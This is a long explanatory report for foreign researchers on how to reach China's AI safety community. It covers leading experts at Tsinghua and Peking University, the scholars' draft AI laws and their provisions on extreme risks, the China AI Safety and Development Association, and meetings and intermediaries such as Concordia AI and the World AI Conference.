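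I-AIIG's main event is the International Forum on AI Cooperation and Governance, which brings together Chinese and foreign experts. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the 2023 forum included a session on the safety of advanced AI. I-AIIG has also hosted a smaller UK-China lunch meeting on AI governance, a format that may be more useful than a conference speech to a foreign researcher with one specific proposal. Xue also appears at other organizations' events, including Concordia AI's July 2026 forum in Shanghai, where the speakers included Yoshua Bengio, according to AI Safety in China.

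Fu Ying was ambassador to Australia and Britain, then a vice minister, and later chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In 2019 she led work on AI principles that included safety and controllability. CISS has run a dialogue with the Brookings Institution since 2019, and the dialogue helped prepare the US-China government talks of May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

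CISS suits foreigners who work on military AI or on how governments should handle a crisis caused by AI. In early 2026 it joined I-AIIG, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups in running a workshop on such crises during the Munich Security Conference, according to Concordia AI. CISS is a less obvious place to discuss chatbot tests, because Fu's strongest ties are to diplomats and the Foreign Ministry plays little part in drafting AI rules. Fu is also honorary chair of I-AIIG and the two institutes share many staff, so a foreigner who approaches both may talk to the same people.

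Fu agrees with many Western researchers that AI poses catastrophic risks, but she doesn't always agree with them about what to do. In a February 2025 newspaper article, she defended open-source models against Bengio, who has warned that releasing increasingly powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness helps people find problems. A foreign researcher who wants limits on open models will probably have to defend that position at CISS.

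Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. There he built up the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, known for its undergraduate programme, the Yao Class. He also heads the university's newer College of AI. At a large AI conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he described advanced AI as a new species many times more powerful than people and predicted that it would eliminate humanity if people did nothing.

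Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his scientific work. The letter shows that the leadership regards Yao highly, but it isn't evidence that Xi has taken his advice on AI risks. Yao may have more influence through his students, since graduates of the Yao Class have gone on to leading AI start-ups and research institutes. A foreigner who writes a technical paper with someone at Yao's institute may therefore reach the people who build Chinese models sooner than the people who regulate them.

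Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior executive at Microsoft and then president of the Chinese internet company Baidu before he founded his institute at Tsinghua. In a December 2025 lecture, he predicted that artificial general intelligence was 15 to 20 years away, but said the threat of AI helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium". He expected AI agents to deal increasingly with each other instead of with people, and to cause unpredictable failures. Concordia AI calls him a prominent voice in Chinese policy discussions, but there is little public evidence that he has a formal role in making AI rules.

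Foreigners can also reach Zhang through international projects. He was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, a Bengio-led review of the evidence on AI risks, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. Scientists can get to know Chinese experts quite well on a project like this because they have to agree on the wording of a long document.

Tsinghua's Institute of AI and Law is also worth knowing. Its director, Shen Weixing, described China's plans for AI legislation to an international audience in Paris in February 2025. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), he listed a legal definition of AI, risk management, transparency and remedies for harm as issues for the law to settle. He also warned against using security as an excuse to sacrifice development,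 so a proposal that ignores its cost to Chinese companies is unlikely to persuade him.

### Papers, visits and the Schwarzman programme

Xue, Yao and Zhang co-wrote a policy paper with foreign researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which has 25 authors and appeared in *Science* in May 2024, warns of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It asks companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Neither China nor any other major AI power has adopted that target. A foreigner can still use the paper to start a conversation at Tsinghua, because three of the university's leading figures have already endorsed its position.

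A foreign scholar who wants a visiting post usually needs a professor willing to act as host, so it makes sense to write to the researcher whose work is closest to their own before contacting the institute. The post gives the visitor time and introductions, but no place on the host's advisory committees.

The Schwarzman Scholars programme, a one-year master's degree at Tsinghua taught in English, is the most accessible route for younger people. It takes students aged 18 to 28 when they apply or enrol, and about 80 percent come from outside China. Xue is the dean, and a student interested in AI policy could ask him or someone at I-AIIG to supervise a project. But the programme covers much more than AI, and students don't necessarily take part in Xue's advisory work. Researchers who are too old to apply may be able to give a talk there.

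### Peking University

There is less evidence of policy influence for Peking University than for Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues singled out four people who helped build CnAISDA. Three were from Tsinghua and none were from Peking University, although Peking University is a member. Part of the gap may arise because English-language research on Chinese AI safety has concentrated on people who go to international meetings, and Tsinghua has several of them. A Peking University professor who writes memos in Chinese and seldom travels could have considerable influence without appearing in this research.

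Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, has the clearest link to the leadership. He co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of very capable AI with Huang Tiejun, who is also a Peking University professor. Gao is hard for many foreigners to approach because he has directed Peng Cheng Lab, which has close links to the Chinese military. Huang is easier to meet through BAAI's conference, though the US export restrictions on BAAI still apply.

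Peking University's Institute for AI researches subjects such as computer vision, machine learning and general AI. Its dean, Zhu Song-Chun, spent almost two decades at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China in 2020. He is also a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body whose members send proposals to the government. In 2023 he used that position to call for faster development of artificial general intelligence, urging China to give it the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites.

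Yang Yaodong's group at the same institute works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Yang earned his doctorate at University College London and later taught at King's College London. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes his group's best-known method, which changes how developers train a model on human judgements. Developers often use a single score for how much people like an answer, which mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. A somewhat harmful answer can then score well if it is useful enough.

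Yang's group trains two separate scores, a reward *R* for helpfulness and a cost *C* for harm. It then adjusts the model to make the average reward as high as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit *d*:

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

The developer must choose the limit, and the people who label the training examples must decide what counts as harm. A Chinese company could therefore use the same method to stop a model from helping with weapons or to enforce political censorship. Foreign co-authors should agree on the labels before the work begins.

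The group's research also bears on open-weight models. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues found that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in their original training when someone trains them further. The effect was stronger in larger models. If this holds for the best current models, a regulator can't assume that a model that passes a safety test will stay safe after users modify it.

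Foreigners have worked with Yang's group. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) has co-authors from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Southern California and the University of Cambridge, as well as Concordia AI. Its co-authors also include Zhu and Gao, who lectured the Politburo on AI. The paper has about 25 authors, so a foreign contributor may never have spoken to Gao. There is no well-documented case of a ministry using the group's methods in a rule or standard.

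The law school takes part in the public debate about AI legislation. In July 2026 its deputy dean, Dai Xin, and Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS gave an interview to the state newspaper *Legal Daily*. The excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) don't distinguish between their views. The two men favour sector-specific rules now and a general AI law once conditions allow. They also want to move some existing requirements, including algorithm registration and security assessments, from administrative rules into higher-level law.

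That last proposal could matter for safety testing, because an agency would find it harder to drop a test required by national law. The excerpts mention "safety red lines" but don't discuss loss of control or weapons. An interview in a state newspaper shows that its editors consider Dai an authority, but not that legislators have asked for his advice.

Younger foreigners can study at the university's Yenching Academy, which offers a master's programme in China studies taught in English, including law and international relations. It resembles the Schwarzman programme, but its dean doesn't have Xue's record in AI policy. For a technical researcher, writing a paper with Yang's group is a better start.

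### The scholars' model laws

Legal scholars outside both universities have written the most detailed proposals for a national AI law, none of which has legal force. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published its first model law in August 2023, a few months after the State Council announced that it would prepare an AI law. A second group, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), published a draft in 2024. CASS has the closer formal tie to the government because it belongs to the State Council.

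Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* summarises the differences. The CASS scholars propose a dedicated AI regulator, special duties for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and licences for high-risk activities. That regulator would take work away from the CAC, MIIT and others, so those agencies have reason to oppose it. The CUPL scholars set duties according to risk and say more about who is liable for harm. Article 9 of their draft, in CSET's translation, requires developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision and audits.

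People close to the ministries have followed this work. CAICT's industry alliance discussed the CUPL draft in 2024. The same year, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, brought together a CAICT researcher and scholars from CUPL, CASS and several other universities to debate an AI law. The journal's editors wrote that most academics had come to favour such a law but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules.

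A third group, at Nanjing University, released a draft on 9 April 2026. It is 13 pages long, while the others are around 30 each, because its authors want a short basic law that leaves the detail to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has proposed three laws to go with it, on risk, innovation and the use of AI by public bodies.

### What the 2026 proposals include on extreme risks

In early 2026 the CASS and CUPL groups both gave extreme risks a more prominent place. CASS published ten planned changes for version 4.0 of its model law. The fourth would require foundation model developers to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks", take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or by one failure setting off others, and provide for early warning and emergency response. The sixth would extend these duties to AI agents.

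State media widely shared an article by the CUPL scholars on ten research topics in AI law. The scholars argued that risks were shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme" as AI became more capable. They called for technical safety standards for frontier models, emergency procedures, and rules on who is accountable when an extreme risk causes harm.

These were outlines of future provisions. When Concordia AI described them in spring 2026, CASS hadn't released the full text of version 4.0. The outlines left open the questions a developer would ask first, such as which models the duties cover, who decides that a risk is unacceptable and whether the state can stop a release. Foreign researchers with experience of safety frameworks could suggest answers.

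The Nanjing draft focuses less on frontier safety. It bans uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and separately lists high-risk activities, such as using AI in courts, hospitals and critical infrastructure. Its closest provision to loss of control seems to be a category for systems whose capacity for automated decision-making or mass dissemination could cause systemic risk, according to AI Safety in China.

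The CUPL group has brought in guest experts, many of whom also worked on the CASS model law. This overlap could lead to a joint position, which legislators would find easier to use than three competing drafts. But it also makes agreement between CASS and CUPL weaker evidence of broad support than it looks. AI Safety in China covered expert draft AI laws again in its issue of 15 October 2026.

### What foreigners can do with the drafts

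Foreigners have mostly translated and commented on the model laws. Concordia AI organised the English version of the first CASS draft, with help from foreign specialists including Rogier Creemers of Leiden University. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, published that version as *Translation* (2023). Within weeks of the draft's release, a group of foreign analysts discussed it in DigiChina's *Forum*. There is no sign that a foreigner belonged to either drafting group.

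Comments could still affect a later version of the CASS model law. CASS has revised it several times, and its scholars can change a clause without asking a ministry. A foreign lawyer could send them comments in Chinese, with a replacement clause and an example of how a similar rule has worked elsewhere. This takes less effort than joining a standards committee, but a change to the model law has no legal effect.

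Chinese scholars already draw on foreign law in this way. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University compared American and European rules on open-source AI before proposing a permanent centre in China to assess the risks of open models. They would sort models by capabilities and how widely they might spread, and put the most dangerous in a high-risk tier. According to Concordia AI, they don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but think this could change quickly if capabilities jump. A foreign researcher could help such scholars by explaining how a rule works in practice, which is hard to learn from its text.

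Zhang Linghan, who led the writing of the CUPL draft, is a natural contact. She served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and writes in English. Her recent articles, however, are less encouraging for anyone hoping for a single AI law.

### Will there be a general AI law?

Zhang has argued that the project is evolving and hasn't stalled. In two essays for the Chinese press, described in an earlier issue of AI Safety in China, she wrote that legislative plans aren't rigid and that the state could add AI provisions to laws it was already revising, such as the road traffic law. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) presents quick rules for specific problems as China's distinctive approach. She may have changed her mind about the best method, or she may be adapting her advice to what officials will accept.

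In April 2026, two articles in state media openly opposed a general AI law, saying that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports an article from about the same time by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. Wang signalled new priorities but kept to earlier thinking on a tailored approach. His article appeared in an academic journal, so officials like him may also read the work of legal scholars who publish in Chinese.

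The government's language then became more favourable. In May the State Council said it was working on "comprehensive legislation", according to Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases*. In July the NDRC called for faster progress on an AI law, according to *人工智能月刊*, the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, and it repeated the call in November. These statements carry more weight than the April articles because they come from bodies involved in the legislative process.

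China still has no official draft of an AI law, though AI legislation was in the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, expressly because China had no dedicated AI law, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*. The guidance covers issues including copyright, cloned voices and accidents with self-driving cars. It helps courts manage without a new law, which could make one seem less urgent.

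"Comprehensive legislation" could also mean a package of amendments and separate laws instead of one statute. That would fit Zhang Linghan's account, but amendments can be weak. For example, Concordia AI found that the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law added no new legal requirements. Geopolitechs doubts that scholars have much effect on policy, since many of their debates about AI governance seem to have had limited influence.

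That doubt is reasonable for whole model laws, which no ministry has adopted, but less so for single provisions, since scholars' suggestions changed the generative AI rules in 2023. A foreign researcher who wants Chinese law to address extreme risks would therefore do better to help with one self-contained provision, such as a duty to report dangerous behaviour by a model. Officials could put it in a general law, an amendment or a CAC regulation, and TC260 could write the reporting format even if the law is never passed.

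## What can the China AI Safety and Development Association do for a foreign researcher?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) can invite a foreign researcher to a meeting and introduce them to one of its members. It is a network that includes most of the institutions discussed so far, and it describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (AISIs). It has no known way for individuals to join, no known research funding and no testing programme of its own. A researcher with a specific project will usually do better to write directly to a member. The association is more useful to foreign governments and institutes that want a single point of contact in China for AI safety.

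### Eight members and two names

Five of the association's eight members are Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The other three are the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao leads, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another MIIT think tank. The list was the same in July 2026 as at the launch in Paris in February 2025.

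Of CnAISDA's members, CCID most surprised Singer and colleagues, because it had played little part in international discussions of AI. It coordinates more than twenty other organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, so its role in CnAISDA may be to provide administrative support or represent industry. It also offers testing services to the military industry, which a foreign university should know before working with it.

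The network's list includes neither the CAC nor TC260, the two bodies that matter most for mandatory testing. Its closest link to them is through individuals. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a late 2025 essay by Singer and colleagues in AI Frontiers, reports that the people featured on the network's website include WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, and one of its vice-chairs, Wei Kai.

CnAISDA has no publicly named director. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reported that just before the launch, the association's website listed ten experts without explaining their roles and gave Tsinghua as the main contact. The listed address and phone number are both at the university. Yao and Xue Lan have led its events, and Fu Ying has been its best-known public advocate, although her name wasn't on the website when Singer and colleagues checked.

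The association's English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that each order may suit its audience. The Chinese name also uses the term "research network", which describes the body better than "association". In English, Fu called it a network, and the launch report from the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) used both word orders on the same page.

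Anyone looking for CnAISDA should search for its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, but check who runs any site they find. DigiChina found an older website that used the same Chinese name with a different English name and didn't identify any people or organisations.

### Compared with Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the usual standard of comparison. The British figures below come from Singer and colleagues' 2025 paper.

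| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | No dedicated staff known | More than 100 full-time |
| Budget | None of its own known | £50 million a year |
| Testing | None of its own, though some members test models | Tests advanced models, for example for help with cyberattacks |
| Legal standing | Not formally part of the government | Part of the government's science and technology department |

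Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget or research team in June 2025, and their AI Frontiers essay found no staff or budget a few months later. Nothing published since then shows a change. In July 2026, I-AIIG still described CnAISDA as a "collaborative network", and I-AIIG, not the association, published the report of the association's main event that month. CnAISDA could have a small secretariat that hasn't been publicly announced, but there is no sign of a research team.

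CnAISDA probably isn't a legal person either. To register in China, an association needs full-time staff and at least 30 member institutions, or 50 members if some are individuals. CnAISDA has eight known members. A foreign university that wants a research agreement would therefore probably have to sign it with Tsinghua or another member, under that member's rules.

Britain's institute isn't a regulator, so it can't order a company to change a model, but it has its own engineers and can decide to run tests itself. To run a test, CnAISDA would have to persuade a member to use the member's own people and money.

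### How close is it to the government?

There is good evidence that the state supports CnAISDA, but it is much less clear which agency is in charge. Fu wrote in a February 2025 newspaper article that CnAISDA was "established with government support". She is a former vice minister who knows the people involved, but she no longer speaks for the government and didn't explain what the support was. I-AIIG made the same claim in similar words in its launch report, but I-AIIG helped to organise the launch, so its report is the network's description of itself and adds little to Fu's statement.

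The most direct evidence of government support came in July 2025 from Huo Fupeng, who runs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the NDRC. He told a public meeting in Shanghai that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on that year's World AI Conference, called this the first public confirmation by an official. But Huo didn't say which agency gave the support, and he heads a centre attached to the NDRC, not the commission itself.

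Sheehan wrote in 2026 that CnAISDA is not formally part of the government, but that he and others "were told that it is under the NDRC". This is second-hand, and he doesn't say who told him. The claim is consistent with Huo's appearance at the meeting and with the NDRC's role in coordinating AI policy. In 2025, Singer and colleagues had also suggested the NDRC as a possible sponsor, but Sheehan commented on a draft of their paper, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

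The strongest evidence thus supports only the general claim that the government backs CnAISDA. A foreign researcher can safely assume that officials approve of its contacts abroad, but not that a paper given to it will reach the NDRC. There is no public account of how the two organizations communicate.

### Red lines and early warnings

At the Paris launch, CnAISDA presented an initiative with six proposals for international cooperation. CnAISDA wants the United Nations to be the central place for consultation on AI governance, with AISIs leading discussions of shared risks and good practice. Other proposals cover misuse by terrorists and criminals, information sharing on safety standards, international expert panels to assess risks, and help for developing countries.

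The third proposal deals most directly with frontier risks. The English version calls for scientists and governments to agree on what the risks are and where the red lines lie, and to set "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. The Chinese version has no word for thresholds and calls only for early warning about such systems. The difference matters because a warning without a threshold can rest on someone's judgement rather than on a measurable level that a model crosses. A foreign researcher who cites this commitment to a Chinese official should check which version the official has read.

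Neither version gives a number, names a dangerous capability or explains what should happen when a model crosses a line. The first proposal says the international community should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which implies some power to stop them, but it doesn't specify who would hold that power. Shanghai AI Laboratory addressed part of this gap five months later with its yellow and red lines, but there is no sign that CnAISDA commissioned the work.

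The initiative is mainly useful to foreign researchers as something to cite. Someone proposing a joint study of early warning signs, for example, can point out that a network of eight leading Chinese institutions has already endorsed the idea. But the document has no legal force, and most of its proposals are for others to carry out.

### Events and company commitments

The launch on 11 February 2025 was an official side event of the Paris AI summit. More than 150 people registered, and foreign speakers could raise extreme risks openly. Max Tegmark called for safety standards that powerful systems must meet before release, as new medicines must. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that preventing loss of control depends on the few countries with the most advanced technology, and that a worldwide network of AI safety institutes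 would be essential.

Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events in Paris, described the new association as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. He thought this structure might show that China's research institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety. His forecast, which has held up so far, was that the association would spend its time on dialogue with foreign institutes and probably not test models in the short term.

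CnAISDA's largest known event was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to Concordia AI, none of the conference's main sessions had focused explicitly on safety before. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the American computer scientist David Patterson. AI Frontiers reports that the panels introduced subjects that were probably new to many in the audience, such as technical ways to verify that others are keeping an agreement.

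At the same session, CAICT and other members released an update to the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. The update was issued in the name of CnAISDA's members, and CAICT led the work. Companies promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and disclose their models' limits. The Chinese security news site Secrss republished the text with CAICT's account of the event.

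The update added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, but it dropped the earlier version's references to agents and robots and didn't define frontier risks. Five more companies signed. Concordia AI counts 22 signatories, while AI Frontiers says DeepSeek, which signed in 2024, was absent from the second round. Both can be true if the 22 include companies that signed only the earlier version. Anyone who wants to hold DeepSeek to the new text would first need to find out whether the company accepted it.

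A new seventh commitment is more useful to foreigners. The companies promise to take part in international discussions of AI safety and to share what they have learned about identifying, assessing and reducing risks. A researcher who wants to interview a signatory's safety team can cite this promise in the request. The company can still refuse, and the examples of good practice that CAICT had collected from signatories by then were rather generic.

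CnAISDA seems to have been less visible at the next international summit, held in India in February 2026. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, describes Chinese participation as more muted than in Paris. Two researchers from the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) took part in the summit's working groups, and one also joined a frontier safety dialogue co-hosted by the Brookings Institution. I-AIIG reported their work under its own name rather than CnAISDA's.

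CnAISDA returned to the World AI Conference on 18 July 2026 and held a closed-door evening meeting on testing, standards and cooperation. More than 70 people attended, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). They included conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies. Three Tsinghua institutes co-hosted the meeting with the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, part of a state publishing group that presents China to foreign audiences. The meeting therefore probably had some publicity purpose as well as a technical one.

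The talks were fairly technical. Yao presented his team's work on automated testing of frontier models and named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which seems to mean the weakening of people's own thinking. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a model for grading the maturity of safety capabilities. WG9, which met in Shanghai the same day, has a similar subject among its priorities for 2026. So foreigners could discuss ideas close to WG9's work without being members.

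### Contact with foreign institutes

Xue said at the launch that CnAISDA would represent China in dialogue and cooperation with AISIs around the world. No joint test, signed agreement or regular exchange between CnAISDA and a foreign AISI is publicly known. Several of the countries represented at the 2026 meeting have AISIs, but I-AIIG's report lists no foreign AISI among the guests.

China was also missing from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when its ten founding members met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to DigiChina, individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. There is no public sign that CnAISDA has joined the network since. Britain's institute had approached Chinese organisations before CnAISDA existed, so foreign institutes may also be maintaining unreported contacts with some of CnAISDA's member organisations.

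### Joining, proposing and attending

All known members of CnAISDA are Chinese institutions, and it has published no application procedure for individuals or foreign organisations. Its founding initiative makes a general appeal for individuals, among others, to work together on AI safety, but creates no form of membership. A foreigner employed by a member, such as Tsinghua, might take part in the network's work on that member's behalf, but no such case is publicly known.

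A foreign researcher can send a proposal to the Tsinghua address, though CnAISDA has no published process for considering one. The proposal has a better chance if it also goes to a named person who could carry it out. A proposal to compare test methods, for example, could sensibly go to Xu Wei of Yao's institute, who spoke about safety benchmarks at the 2026 meeting. CnAISDA could then invite a second member to take part.

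Attending is much easier. Anyone could watch the 2025 session online through the state broadcaster, which billed it as a public forum, according to CGTN's *Live* (2025). The smaller 2026 meeting was more useful for making contacts, but it was closed to the public. I-AIIG doesn't explain in its report how the organisers chose the guests. National delegations and embassy officials attended, so a researcher could ask their country's science attaché in Beijing for an introduction, or contact I-AIIG before the next conference.

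### Do the members matter more?

Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA's real impact to come through its members, whose standing had risen with its successful launch. Events since then mostly support this expectation. CAICT led the work on the company commitments and had already produced the first version without CnAISDA. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for frontier risks under its own name.

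CnAISDA deserves more credit for the 2025 conference session, which brought rival institutions, a senior Shanghai official and well-known foreign scientists together to discuss safety. But its members may not have needed the association for this, since Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to organise another main session that year, on scientific frontiers, and used it to present its own safety work.

The network also added few new people. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 review by the think tank IAPS, had already described most of CnAISDA's members, according to a note IAPS added to the review's web page in August 2025. A foreigner who had used the review to choose contacts in 2024 would have had little reason to change them.

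Singer and colleagues partly answer their own criticism by arguing that a clear "docking point" for international coordination could be useful even if CnAISDA adds no staff or expertise. This argument is persuasive for governments, because before 2025 a foreign AISI had to guess which of several competing Chinese institutions could speak for the others, and choosing one might have offended the rest. An AISI can now write to CnAISDA, knowing that the Chinese government has approved the association for this purpose.

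The argument is weaker for a single researcher, who rarely needs anyone to speak for China. Someone who wants to run a deception test with CAICT gains little by asking Tsinghua first, and may lose time. CnAISDA is more useful for a project that needs several of its members, such as a trial in which CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a foreign institute run the same test and compare results. Such a trial would also be CnAISDA's first known joint technical work with a foreign partner.

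## Which meetings and go-betweens connect foreigners with these bodies?

Foreigners usually reach Chinese AI safety experts through a mutual contact or through Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works with both groups. The World AI Conference in Shanghai is the easiest place to meet many of these experts in one trip. The World Internet Conference has closer ties to the CAC, which organises it, and a Cambridge researcher helps lead the conference's work on AI safety. The Chinese and US governments agreed in 2026 to restart their talks about AI, but independent researchers have no known role in them.

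### How first contact is made

Few Chinese institutions publish a procedure for outsiders who want to work with them, so introductions matter. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge leads the World Internet Conference's AI safety programme with Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. They had already worked together for years, and in 2020 they published a paper on cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics. The World Internet Conference also lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as co-director of a China-UK research centre on the subject, a post Zeng has also held.

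A researcher without such a history can ask a co-author for an introduction, approach a speaker after a talk, or write to a go-between. A good go-between knows who at an institute does the relevant work and whether that person is free to meet foreigners. The go-between can also vouch for the newcomer, which matters to Chinese staff who may have to explain the contact to their employer.

Writing in Chinese to a named person about something they have already published helps. The message should say what each side would do and what both could publish at the end. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May 2026 that China would exchange testing methods and incident reports on equal terms but would not let the United States incorporate it into American frameworks. She was writing about governments, but a proposal that a Chinese laboratory simply adopt a Western test may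 meet the same objection.

### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, a former J.P. Morgan investment banker, founded Concordia AI (安远AI) and runs it from Beijing. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a contributor's biography from a Singapore conference, also lists him as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation with British roots. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng manages Concordia AI's work with the United Nations, the international AI summits and unofficial dialogues. She used to work with Wang Jisi, a well-known scholar of international relations at Peking University, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Staff with ties like these can introduce foreign researchers to people they know personally.

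It is unclear how many people work at Concordia AI, but in spring 2026 it was expecting seven new staff for research, events and safety testing. It is a social enterprise, usually an organisation with a public purpose that earns some of its income, but there is no well-known public account of its donors or clients. Universities and charities planning a joint project should ask who funds it, because their own rules may restrict money from certain governments or companies.

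Concordia AI works with CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which gives it regular contact with people who write Chinese standards. It also tests leading models itself, and its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks how dangerous and how well protected they are. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. AI Safety in China noted in late 2025 that *People's Daily* and a newspaper of the state news agency Xinhua had covered the platform. This coverage strongly suggests that officials do not distrust Concordia AI.

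Much of its work as a go-between happens at events. It holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference and arranges smaller meetings abroad, which may be easier to attend for researchers who can't easily travel to China. In autumn 2025 it co-hosted a workshop in Singapore on AI and cybersecurity with Nanyang Technological University and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. A few weeks later it organised a meetup there with the American safety group FAR.AI and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. A meetup like this is a sensible first step for someone who has a question but no project yet.

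Relying on Concordia AI alone has drawbacks. It organises many of the meetings, takes part in some of the research and writes the newsletter from which English readers learn about both. It also needs good relations with Chinese institutions to keep working in Beijing, which may make it slower to criticise them. It does criticise CAICT's narrow tests in its newsletter and often notes when a policy's effect is uncertain, so there is no sign that this has made it unreliable. But a foreigner who wants a second opinion should also talk to someone who doesn't depend on the same relationships, such as an academic who studies Chinese politics.

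### The main meetings

| Meeting | Who attends | How people get in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Conference | Officials, companies, scientists and the public | Tickets, with invitations for closed sessions | Policy announcements and contacts |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | Invitation from the organisers | Signed public statements |
| CISS-Brookings dialogue | Former officials and security specialists | Invitation from either institution | Preparation for official talks |
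| Munich crisis workshop | Policy experts from several countries | Invitation from a host | No published result known |
| World Internet Conference safety programme | Chinese companies and institutes, with some foreign experts | Invitation, or membership for organisations | Annual reports |

### The World AI Conference

The World AI Conference (WAIC) takes place in Shanghai every July. In 2025 it drew over 1,500 guests from more than 30 countries and regions, according to the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website. China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the conference in 2024 and 2025. Xi Jinping attended in person for the first time in 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported (Vaid 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). The day before the 2026 conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental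 body based in Shanghai that will focus on helping developing countries build and use AI.

Xi talked about AI safety in his speech, which made it a safer subject for everyone else at the conference, but his presence didn't bring researchers any closer to him. Researchers get more from the side events. Concordia AI's 2024 forum brought Bengio together with Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, and Zhang Linghan, who led the writing of one of the model AI laws. AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI holds the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum* also lists Zeng Yi as a speaker.

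Bengio and Zhou spoke at the forum again in 2026, along with Xue Lan of Tsinghua, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology. According to AI Safety in China, they discussed open-weight models, self-improving AI and global governance. Concordia AI invited its newsletter's readers, so foreigners could hear about the forum without a personal contact. Zhou chairs the TC260 working group that writes AI safety standards, and he appears alongside foreign safety researchers at few other public events.

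*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two American visitors' differing views of what Chinese contacts will discuss. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators were still concerned mainly with controlling information and that companies treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules. He concluded that proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had a better chance than proposals about loss of control, which were unlikely to get far. Paul Triolo thought Chinese thinking had changed a good deal in a year, and quoted a leading safety researcher who said Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

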